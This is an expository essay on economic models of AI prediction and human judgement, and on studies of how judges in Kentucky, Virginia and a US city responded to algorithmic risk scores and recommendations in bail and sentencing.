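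The logic resembles what Ben Bernanke called the "bad news principle" in a 1983 paper on irreversible investments. A firm benefits from waiting to invest only because it might learn something bad enough to make it abandon the project. In slides for a February 2018 workshop, Agrawal and colleagues applied the idea to radiology, where an invasive examination is the safe action and waiting is the risky one. Better scans let doctors wait more often, which makes it more valuable to notice a reason not to wait.

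The model assumes that people never see a hidden cost that isn't there, and its result depends on this. In the example, a false alarm makes the person give up a risky action that would have yielded 12 on average and take 6 instead. If someone notices every real hidden cost but also raises a false alarm in more than one in nine of the good-state cases without one, they would do better to follow the prediction every time. This matters for bail because Kleinberg and colleagues found that whatever New York judges were responding to outside the files made their decisions worse on balance.

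### Leaving low-stakes decisions to the machine

People who make many decisions can't think hard about all of them. In an extension of the model, a person faces many kinds of decision, which differ in Δ, the size of the hidden gains and losses. They choose which kinds to monitor and do whatever the prediction implies in the rest. The more kinds they monitor, the worse they become at spotting hidden losses in any of them.

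Suppose predictions are perfect and there are two equally common kinds of decision. In the low-stakes kind, Δ is 6 and catching every hidden cost adds 0.25 to the average payoff, as in the table. In the high-stakes kind, Δ is 20 and catching every hidden cost adds 2. A person who monitors only the high-stakes decisions catches 90 per cent of their hidden costs and gains 1.8 for every two decisions, one of each kind. A person who monitors both kinds catches only 70 per cent of the hidden costs in each and gains 1.4 + 0.175 = 1.575. The person therefore does better by leaving the low-stakes decisions to the machine, even though their input would improve those decisions.

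Agrawal and colleagues say the machine has "real authority" over these decisions, although the person still has the formal right to make them. They take the distinction from a 1997 paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole about bosses who approve their subordinates' proposals without checking them. (Athey, Bryan and Gans later asked when an organisation should give the algorithm formal authority too.) An auditor who reviewed the low-stakes decisions would find mistakes that the person could have caught, but this would not prove that the person used their time badly.

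If high-stakes decisions become more common, the person hands more of the other kinds to the machine to concentrate on the high-stakes ones. Better prediction makes spotting hidden costs more valuable in every kind of decision, so the person could respond by monitoring more kinds, or by monitoring fewer kinds more carefully.

### How good is the person at thinking?

So far, the person has known the risky action's usual payoff in each state. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, they have to discover it by thinking about that state. There are again two states and a safe action that yields S in both. The risky action yields either R or r in each state, and before thinking, the person believes that it yields R with probability v in either state. The safe action is still the default, and Agrawal and colleagues assume it remains the best choice for someone who knows that the risky action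 is good in one state and bad in the other but not which state they are in.

Thinking about a state succeeds with probability λ at each attempt. After a failed attempt the person can try again, but the delay reduces the final payoff, leaving a fraction δ of its value. On average, someone who keeps thinking until they succeed retains a fraction q of the payoff:

q = λ / [1 − (1 − λ)δ]

If half of attempts succeed and each failure loses a fifth of what a success gains, q is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Better thinkers have a higher q, so q measures the quality of judgement.

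A prediction tells the person which state has arisen. On its own this is useless, because they still don't know whether the risky action is good in that state. But it means that they only have to think about one state, and they can then take the risky action if it turns out to be good. This gives an expected payoff of

q[vR + (1 − v)S]

Without a prediction, they think about one state first. If the risky action is bad there, they play safe. If it is good, they think about the other state as well, and take the risky action only if it is good in both. The expected payoff is

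q{vq[vR + (1 − v)S] + (1 − v)S}

They can also choose the safe action without thinking, with or without a prediction. They could gamble after thinking about just one state, but this is never the best choice with the numbers used here. In the next table, R = 10, S = 6 and r = −3 as before, v is 0.5, and the two states are equally likely.

| Quality of judgement (q) | Best payoff without prediction | Best payoff with prediction | Value of prediction |
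|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.00 | 7.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 6.46 | 7.60 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

When q is below 0.75, thinking about even a single state is not worthwhile, so the person chooses the safe option and the prediction is worthless. Between 0.75 and about 0.91, they think only if they have a prediction. A better thinker gains more from the prediction, so prediction and judgement are complements. Above 0.91, they would think about both states even without a prediction. The prediction is still worth having because it saves them a round of thinking, but it saves less the better they are at thinking, so prediction and judgement are substitutes.

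Agrawal and colleagues say that prediction and judgement are generally complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. This summary of their result matches the lower threshold but omits the upper one, above which judgement is so easy that the two are substitutes.

The two papers also reach opposite conclusions about design. Suppose a developer can make an algorithm offer predictions more often only by making them less reliable. According to *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, better judgement about hidden costs favours the more frequent but less reliable predictions, at least when the hidden costs are large. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* concludes that better judgement makes reliability more valuable relative to frequency, but does not derive the result.

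### Many situations, and automation

Most real decisions involve more than two possible situations. Suppose there are ten, all equally likely, and the algorithm can recognise some of them but cannot tell the others apart. The person thinks about the situation if the algorithm recognises it, and otherwise takes the safe action. With the same payoffs as before, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.32 to the average payoff if the algorithm recognises four situations and 0.64 if it recognises eight, so judgement is more valuable with the better algorithm. If the number of possible situations grows and the algorithm doesn't improve, judgement becomes less valuable because the person takes the safe action more often.

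This changes if the organisation can write down in advance what to do. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that people will then handle the less common situations that the algorithm recognises but nobody has yet thought through. A machine can handle the most common situations, because someone has already worked out the best action, and it can apply a default when the algorithm doesn't recognise the situation at all. For example, a bank might automatically approve a customer's weekly shopping and refuse any payment its algorithm doesn't recognise, but ask an analyst about a large purchase by someone who has just moved abroad.

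Better prediction therefore gives people new situations to judge, but once they have judged them, the organisation may be able to automate those decisions too. Complexity does not necessarily protect jobs, though economists often assume it does. When a situation is so complex that nobody knows what to do, a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. The judgement that remains for people is hard to specify in a contract, so Agrawal and colleagues expect employers to rely less on objective performance measures and more on subjective assessments of their staff.

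### Could an algorithm learn judgement?

The forecasts about human work assume that only people can supply judgement. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that judgement was uniquely human "at the moment", because no machine could work out the payoffs. Andrea Prat made a stronger claim in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), arguing that analysing big data cannot solve the problem of judgement.

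Prat gives the example of university admissions, where an algorithm trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades. But a university ultimately wants graduates who add to its reputation and help keep it financially sound, and nobody knows exactly how grades contribute to those goals. People also react to algorithms. Applicants pay consultants to find out what admissions offices look for, and fraudsters change their methods to get past a bank's checks. An organisation has to judge how people will respond to a new algorithm before it has any data on their responses.

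Judgement in these models includes both working out what an action will lead to and deciding how much each consequence matters. Data can help much more with the first task, which is sometimes just prediction with a long delay. A bank can already count how many customers leave after it wrongly refuses a payment, and in thirty years a university could check its records to see whether students with high grades became distinguished or generous graduates. But the records can't show how much the university should care about its reputation compared with its finances.

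Agrawal and colleagues expected algorithms to learn some judgement. When someone rejects a risky action because they have noticed a hidden cost, their decision becomes data. After enough such decisions, the algorithm may learn when these costs arise. The chapter "Predicting Judgment" in the economists' book *Prediction Machines* (2018) gives the example of self-driving cars. Human drivers brake in a way that is comfortable for passengers, and Waymo had to teach its cars to do the same.

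They also foresaw limits, since some events are too rare to learn from and some people will refuse to share private data. Workers who expect the algorithm to replace them may sabotage its training. An organisation might also need to withhold predictions occasionally, because people reveal how they spot hidden opportunities only when they have no prediction to act on.

Algorithms also have difficulty learning judgement from people's decisions, because every decision combines a prediction with a judgement. If an analyst refuses a payment, the refusal doesn't show whether the analyst thought that fraud was likely or only that it would be costly. Imitation can still be useful, since Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm for predicting judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, but the algorithm will copy any mistakes that people share.

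In a later interview with the podcast Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*, Goldfarb agreed that an algorithm with enough data could in principle learn to predict people's judgement, leaving them to make higher-level choices. (Goldfarb credited the idea to Prat, whose published comment argues the opposite.) One such choice is which software to buy, since the buyer also lets whoever built it make some decisions about what matters. Goldfarb described someone in charge of AI at a large healthcare organisation who used to build tools and now hears at least 20 sales pitches a week and picks one or two. That job depends on knowing which decisions the staff would be willing to give up.

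### How the theory has changed

*Power and Prediction*, the three economists' 2022 book, considers who should exercise judgement once a machine makes the predictions. A doctor who diagnoses a patient and chooses the treatment both predicts and judges, but if an algorithm makes the diagnosis, someone else could choose the treatment. According to The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, the book argues that organisations will have to replace catch-all rules with customised decisions, and will get the full benefit of AI only if they reorganise.

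*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) covers any tool that helps people think, from design software to AI models. It distinguishes three abilities. Opportunity judgement is the ability to spot something worth improving. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out the improvement. Payoff judgement is the ability to make good use of the result, such as knowing which treatment suits a diagnosis. A tool substitutes for implementation skill, and people who use it put in less effort.

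In the 2025 model, tools always make opportunity judgement more valuable, because they make each improvement that someone spots worth more. An opportunity in this model is an extra piece of work that nobody would otherwise do. The 2018 result, that prediction makes it less valuable to spot hidden opportunities, differs because a hidden opportunity in that model was a reason to take a risk, and someone with a favourable prediction would take the risk anyway.

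Whether better prediction makes payoff judgement more valuable depends on how much it reduces people's effort. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 per cent of diagnoses right. If the doctor and an AI tool together get 90 per cent right, knowing how to treat each disease becomes more valuable. But the doctor might put in so much less effort that together they get only 75 per cent right. The doctor could still prefer to use the tool because it saves effort, but knowing the right treatments would become less valuable. In the paper's medical example, accuracy always rises. In its general model, accuracy can fall. With the formula that Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, the tool's help exactly offsets the lost effort.

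There is little direct evidence on these different abilities. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments, and helped stronger debaters improve their credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation skill and the other qualities reflect judgement. This fits their theory, but the experiment did not measure the two abilities separately.

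They also argue that better tools may make full automation less likely. An automated system has to follow judgement that someone specified in advance, whereas a person can adapt. Suppose that success at a task is worth 10. A person with a tool succeeds 80 per cent of the time and spends effort worth 2, for a net value of 6. An automated system succeeds 90 per cent of the time and requires no effort. But it finds only 80 per cent of the opportunities that a person would, and makes good use of its successes only 80 per cent as often, so its value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.76. If a better tool halves the person's effort, the person's net value rises to 7, which widens the gap with automation.

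This argument assumes that the tool improves but the automated system does not. If the same advance in AI also raised both of the system's 80 per cent figures to 90, the system's value would be 7.29, and automation would be the better choice. The model also assumes that a machine's judgement is never better than a person's. Agrawal and colleagues say that automation has succeeded in some predictable tasks where the judgement needed is minimal and stable, such as financial fraud detection.

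### When a language model proposes the valuation

In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could do judgement. By 2025, they described generative AI as providing aspects of both opportunity judgement and payoff judgement. A bank can now ask a language model how much a wrongly refused payment costs, and get a figure with reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that language models could help with business strategy, which computers previously couldn't do because it depends on interpreting news, reports and other text. Businesses can also use the models to estimate what customers want. Ethier (2026), in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim at Some of AI's Biggest Assumptions*, reports that James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe found that language models can sometimes approximate human surveys in market research.

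The formulas apply whether a person or a language model supplies the judgement. In both cases, better fraud prediction can make it more valuable to know the cost of offending a customer. But if the model's valuations are as good as a person's, the theory gives no reason to expect better prediction to increase demand for human judgement.

Machine judgement that takes little time or attention would also change some of the results. A language model that makes judgements almost instantly would have a q close to 1, in the range where prediction and judgement are substitutes. In the attention model, people neglect low-stakes decisions only because watching more decisions makes them worse at each. A language model without this limitation could check every decision for hidden costs, including low-stakes ones.

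An organisation can trust a model's valuations more when it can check them. The bank can compare the model's estimate of the cost of offending a customer with its own records. But no record shows how many missed court dates would justify one needless detention. A language model can propose a number, or predict what most people would say, but someone with the proper authority still has to adopt it. Goldfarb similarly says in the interview that even very capable machines, if their purpose is to help people, need to learn from people what they want. People leave much of that unstated, and Goldfarb doesn't know whether machines will be able to infer it.

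People may also want different things. Kasy (2026), in a *Book review* of Gans's textbook *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that economists should pay more attention to conflicts over what algorithms should achieve. Social media companies design their algorithms to keep users engaged, which brings in advertising revenue. If this harms users' mental health or democracy, Kasy attributes the harm less to the engineers' poor judgement than to whose objectives the algorithms serve. At a bail hearing, the defendant, the judge and the public may each weigh detention against missed court dates differently. An algorithm might predict all three weightings correctly, but that would not determine which one the court should use.

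## Do judges decide differently when they are given a risk score?

A legislature can attach recommendations to risk scores to show judges how it would weigh missed court dates against detention. Kentucky's legislature did this in June 2011, when it recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but left judges free to decide as they had before.

### Kentucky's reform and its fading effect

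At first, many judges became more lenient. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, according to The Intercept (2020), which drew on research by the law professor Megan Stevenson. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers more than a million criminal cases, shows that the law had much less effect on how many people left jail before trial. Some defendants can afford money bail, so they go home whether or not a judge requires it.

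Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased in Kentucky as judges released a few more people. Kleinberg and colleagues had estimated that New York could jail fewer people without more missed court dates, but only by choosing more accurately whom to release. Missed court dates in Kentucky may also have increased because defendants who would once have paid bail no longer stood to lose money by missing court. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state.

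The change in bail decisions then faded, and more than half of the initial increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". An evaluation that stopped after the first year would have greatly overstated the lasting effect. Judges could easily return to their old habits because overriding the recommendation took only a few words on the phone. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 scoring method after June 2013, so part of the decline may have happened under a different tool.

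These figures describe the effect of the whole law, which also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That would have changed which defendants came before a judge, and this alone could have changed bail decisions.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the method of calculating scores stayed the same. The sample leaves out offences for which police were to issue citations under the new law.

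Albright's first design is a difference-in-differences comparison. It takes the increase after the law in how often judges granted low-risk and moderate-risk defendants release without money bail, and subtracts any change for high-risk defendants, who never received a recommendation. The difference was 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50 per cent from the starting rate of 31 per cent.

The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Among defendants who scored 0, the share released without money bail rose by 14.8 percentage points, from 60 per cent. Among those who scored 13, just below the cut-off for high risk, it rose by 10.1 percentage points, from 18 per cent. Relative to the starting rate, the increase was about a quarter for the first group and more than half for the second.

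The second design compares defendants just below that cut-off with those just above it. Someone with 13 points poses almost the same risk as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 received a recommendation for release. After that date, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail.

The recommendation doesn't account for the whole gap. A judge also hears "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called difference-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent rate for defendants with a risk score of 14.

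| Gap in release without money bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The subtraction works perfectly only if judges always heard the risk level before the law, but officers didn't have to mention it until June 2011. In the second row of the table, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received the same recommendation, so the gap between them shows the effect of the label. If that gap was smaller before the law only because some judges weren't hearing the label, then judges heard it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

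In the other fifth of cases, the law introduced the label and the recommendation together. Albright calculates that being labelled moderate rather than high risk raised the rate of lenient decisions by at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8). Across all cases, the label therefore contributed at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points, and the recommendation alone added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. The estimate that recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases comes from this range.

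That range reflects uncertainty about the label but not sampling error. The 80 per cent figure depends on estimates from before the law, which are noisy because the data begin less than three months before it took effect.

A simpler check gives some reassurance. About 7 per cent of the cases involved a minor charge and a defendant with no risk factors. A judge would have known these defendants were low risk without hearing the label, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

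### Information or blame?

It is odd that a recommendation should matter to a judge who already knows the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it lets the judge share the blame for a mistake, and a formal model shows how this changes decisions. Suppose a defendant would miss court or be rearrested with probability m if released without money bail, and the judge would then suffer blame B. With money bail, the defendant stays in jail with probability d, at a cost J to the judge. A defendant who pays and then commits a crime costs the judge nothing, because demanding money looks like the right decision in hindsight. The judge grants release without money bail if

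m × B < d × J

For example, let d be 0.4, J be 5 and B be 20. Setting money bail gives the judge an average loss of 2, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, B falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The judge now releases a defendant with a 15 per cent risk instead of setting money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same. High-risk defendants get no recommendation, so the judge's decisions about them don't change.

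Albright's results are good evidence that judges do not respond to recommendations only because they learn about defendants from them. In Kentucky, a recommendation for release meant that the risk level was low or moderate, which the judge had usually just heard from the pretrial officer. If recommendations only conveyed information, they should therefore have had no effect.

These results are weaker evidence that blame in particular explains the change. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason to disagree. Both explanations also predict more leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and no change for the rest. Judges might also have learned something from the recommendation. They can't tell from the label "moderate" how often such defendants miss court, but they could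 infer from the recommendation that the rate is fairly low. This is less plausible for first-time defendants on minor charges, and decisions about them changed as well.

Nobody recorded what the judges feared, and Albright claims only that the results are consistent with the blame theory. The direct support is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The theory also doesn't easily explain the fading that Stevenson found. A judge in 2016 could still have pointed to the legislature's recommendation, so it should have kept protecting judges from blame, unless they had discovered that it offered little protection.

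Other evidence supports the broader claim that recommendations themselves influence decisions. In a 2012 study that Albright cites, Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at sentencing guidelines, an older kind of recommendation that officials calculate by hand, sometimes with mistakes. Judges gave longer sentences when a mistake made the recommendation too high and shorter ones when it made the recommendation too low, even though the facts of the case were the same.

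### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared Kentucky with Virginia, which had introduced risk scores for sentencing. In both states the scores supported less incarceration for many defendants, but the incarceration rate changed little or not at all. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac concluded that Virginia's judges had nevertheless changed their decisions in response to the scores.

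Virginia lengthened sentences for violent offenders in 1994. To free up prison beds, the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a checklist that predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. The checklist covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who have no record of violence and who would go to jail or prison under the ordinary guidelines. If someone scores below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

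Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper compares offenders whose risk scores were just below the cut-off with those just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Prosecutors also see the scores and negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve, so some of this difference may be due to prosecutors' decisions.

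To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders who were eligible for a score with offenders who were not, before and after July 2002. One version of this comparison, in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), gives these results:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 percentage point | 0.9 |
| Sentence length | about +4% | about 2% |
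| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 percentage points | 0.5 |

None of the three estimates differs significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. They are also precise enough to rule out the improvements that the reform's supporters wanted. At the 95 per cent confidence level, any fall in incarceration was at most 0.7 percentage points, and any fall in new convictions was at most 0.2 percentage points.

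The worksheet could recommend a more lenient sentence but not a harsher one. It still failed to reduce incarceration, because judges also reacted when it made no recommendation. The 2019 working paper estimates that sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores, but rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. Judges or prosecutors seem to have taken the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

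In Kentucky, by contrast, decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed when judges began receiving the recommendations. This may be because Kentucky's judges usually knew the risk level already, so the lack of a recommendation gave them no new information. Virginia's judges received the score and the recommendation together, so they could learn something about a defendant's risk from an empty recommendation box.

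### Why judges departed from the scores

Virginia's judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations they received for an alternative punishment. Their departures favoured people under 23, who were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older people with the same score and the same sentence under the guidelines.

One possible reason is that the checklist overstated the risk of young offenders and judges were correcting it. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building a second prediction from much more information, including exact age and race. In their appendix, they compare offenders who had the same judge, the same guidelines sentence and similar scores on both measures. The younger ones still received sentences about 23 per cent shorter. Women's sentences were about 12 per cent shorter than men's, and black offenders' sentences were about 13 per cent longer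 than those of otherwise similar offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute the leniency towards young people to a long tradition of treating them as less to blame for their crimes. But youth is also one of the best predictors of reoffending. Virginia's checklist added 13 points for being under 30, but only 9 for having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult. A judge who is reluctant to lock up a 20-year-old disregards one of the most informative parts of the score.

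The economists suggest that earlier research, including Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York, may have counted this kind of mercy as bad prediction. The argument is strongest for sentencing, where the law allows judges to consider culpability. It may also apply to bail, because judges may dislike jailing teenagers regardless of the law. But it can't explain all the mistakes in New York, because at least a fifth of the busiest judges failed Rambachan's test even when it allowed them to hold young defendants to a different standard.

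Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In the 2019 version, anyone scoring below the cut-off avoids jail and prison, and everyone else receives the sentence that judges typically gave to people with the same score and guidelines sentence. The table shows how people under 23 would have fared compared with older offenders.

| Change for people under 23, relative to older offenders | What happened | With full compliance |
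|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | about +12% | about +45% |

The published article concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. The size of the reduction depends on what counts as adherence, because the worksheet recommended an alternative punishment without specifying which one. According to the appendix, the incarceration rate among eligible offenders would have fallen by 19 percentage points if nobody below the cut-off had gone to jail or prison. It would have fallen by 7 points if those facing prison had instead spent a year in a local jail.

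In a third version, the rate would have risen by 5 points. This version also gives everyone above the cut-off the average sentence for people with their score and guidelines sentence. Everyone above the cut-off therefore goes to prison, including some who actually received probation, because an average of prison terms and probation still includes some prison time.

Because of the selective labels problem, the simulations don't show how full compliance would have affected crime. There is reason to doubt that it would have reduced crime much. If we pick at random one person who was later convicted of a new felony and one who was not, Virginia's score ranks the first as riskier 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac's own algorithm, which used more data and a more flexible method, did so only 59.1 per cent of the time. The people who receive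 a score have similar offences and no record of violence, so it is hard to tell which of them are riskier.

Stevenson and Doleac considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up. They found no sign of this. Offenders who went to jail or prison because they were just above the cut-off had fewer new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing.

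### Differences between judges

An average effect can hide large differences between courtrooms. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* (2020) that the use of risk scores in Virginia varied widely and that judges disagreed about their value. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the scores, and 38 per cent said they relied mainly on their own experience.

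In the 2019 working paper, new convictions did not fall even in the courts of the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off. This suggests that the scores did not fail only because sceptical judges ignored them. In these judges' courts, sentences for black offenders rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white offenders, whereas there was no clear change across the state as a whole. Black offenders had higher scores on average, partly because the checklist counted unemployment and earlier incarceration. These judges were also more lenient to white offenders with high scores than to black offenders with the same scores.

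A score may also affect how judges see some groups of defendants. Jennifer Skeem and colleagues asked practising judges to sentence invented offenders, and showed some of them a risk assessment. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, the assessment led judges to sentence relatively poor defendants more harshly, but not affluent ones. The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, so the experiment is better evidence that such a reaction is possible than of how common it is in court.

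In Virginia, as in Kentucky, judges seem to have relied on the scores less over time. The working paper interprets this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. It argues that risk scores are unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from the recommendations.

Many American courts have nonetheless adopted risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and another six where at least one county uses or permits it. The list is only a rough guide, because 11 of the 27 entries rely on a single 2014 article, and in some states judges may consider a score but don't have to. In a 2020 survey, the Electronic Privacy Information Center found that every state used an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system.

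### When judges have more to fear

If blame affects how judges use algorithms, it should matter most where a mistake would cause the most outrage. In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate risk score for people convicted of sexual offences that could only make the sentencing guidelines harsher. For scores above the first cut-off, the longest recommended sentence rose by half, and for those above the highest, it quadrupled.

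Stevenson and Doleac estimate that, for rape, the chance of incarceration nevertheless fell by 5 percentage points and the average sentence by about 24 per cent. Offenders just above the first cut-off received longer sentences than those just below it, so the fall must have come from people with low scores. Several judges told the economists that a low score gave them a second opinion to point to if a lenient decision went wrong. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential campaign.

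They consider a change in blame a better explanation than information, because the score ranked offenders against each other without giving the probability that any of them would reoffend. But a ranking could lower the average without any change in blame. Judges were already sending almost everyone convicted of a sexual offence to jail or prison, so learning that someone ranked low could lead a judge to decide against incarceration, but learning that someone ranked high usually left the decision to incarcerate unchanged.

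Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault became longer after the same reform. If low scores protected judges in rape cases, they should have protected them here too. However, Virginia had also started using the score to calculate the basic guidelines sentence for sexual assault, but not for rape, and this change could have outweighed any protection.

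People with less independence than judges may follow recommendations much more closely. Hausman (2024), in *Risk Assessment as Policy*, studied officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, who decide whether to detain people facing deportation. The officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, whereas Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. When the agency removed recommendations for release from its tool, the release rate fell by half, although Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Hausman suggests the officers may not have felt free to disagree.

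*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections to keep their jobs, and so had more to lose when an election was near. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

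This fits the idea that judges fear blame for releasing the wrong person. It is less clear that the recommendation itself caused the extra detentions, since a judge facing an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. The extra detentions barely changed the rate of misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

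## When people overrule an algorithm, do they know something it does not?

Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations for an alternative punishment, but we can't tell from that rate whether they were right. Bail decisions are easier to test than sentencing decisions because judges have fewer legitimate aims when setting bail. If bail judges have useful information that the algorithm lacks, their overrides should lead to fewer missed court dates and new offences than following the algorithm alone would.

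In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) ran this test in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Both the published abstract and the 2023 working paper report these shares, and the working paper gives more detailed figures.

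### Overrides in one city

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 per cent of cases. Otherwise it recommended release, sometimes with regular check-ins.

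The report also contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from the pretrial officer that the defendant might be a threat to others. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, so the researchers could read most of what the judge knew. The hearing took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, which gave judges little chance to learn anything by talking to the defendant.

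Judges detained 12 per cent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Together these overrides made up 18 per cent of all cases. People who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay money bail are counted as detained.

### Comparing judges at their own release rate

A judge who agrees with the algorithm about risk may still override it to release more or fewer defendants than it recommends. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as that judge.

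Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a new offence, a misconduct rate of 17.5 per cent. If the algorithm released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, perhaps only 12 would do so, or 15 per cent. The effect of the judge's discretion is the difference between the two rates:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

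Here Δ is 2.5 percentage points, so the judge's choices made the outcome worse. A judge who was more lenient than the recommendations but still released people in order of their scores would have a Δ of zero. A judge who had useful private information and used it well would have a negative Δ.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

The judge may have jailed some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would release, which raises the selective labels problem again. As in New York, the assignment of cases to judges was close to random. The researchers' method relies on this and has four steps:

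1. Take all the defendants whose scores fall below a particular cut-off. For each judge, calculate what share of them the judge released and how many of those released went on to commit misconduct.
2. Plot the judges on a graph, draw the straight line that fits them best, and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing, so the line's height at that point is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group.
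3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from each judge's actual rate.

The line reaches 13.8 per cent (standard error 0.8) for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7 per cent (standard error 1.0) for all defendants. A judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck, so the researchers also corrected for sampling error when they estimated how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

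The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, the missing outcomes could be anything, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But the line doesn't have to extend far among low-scoring defendants, because some judges released nearly all of them. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any possible outcome beyond that point, they still found at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

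### How the judges did

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct, compared with the algorithm | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 |

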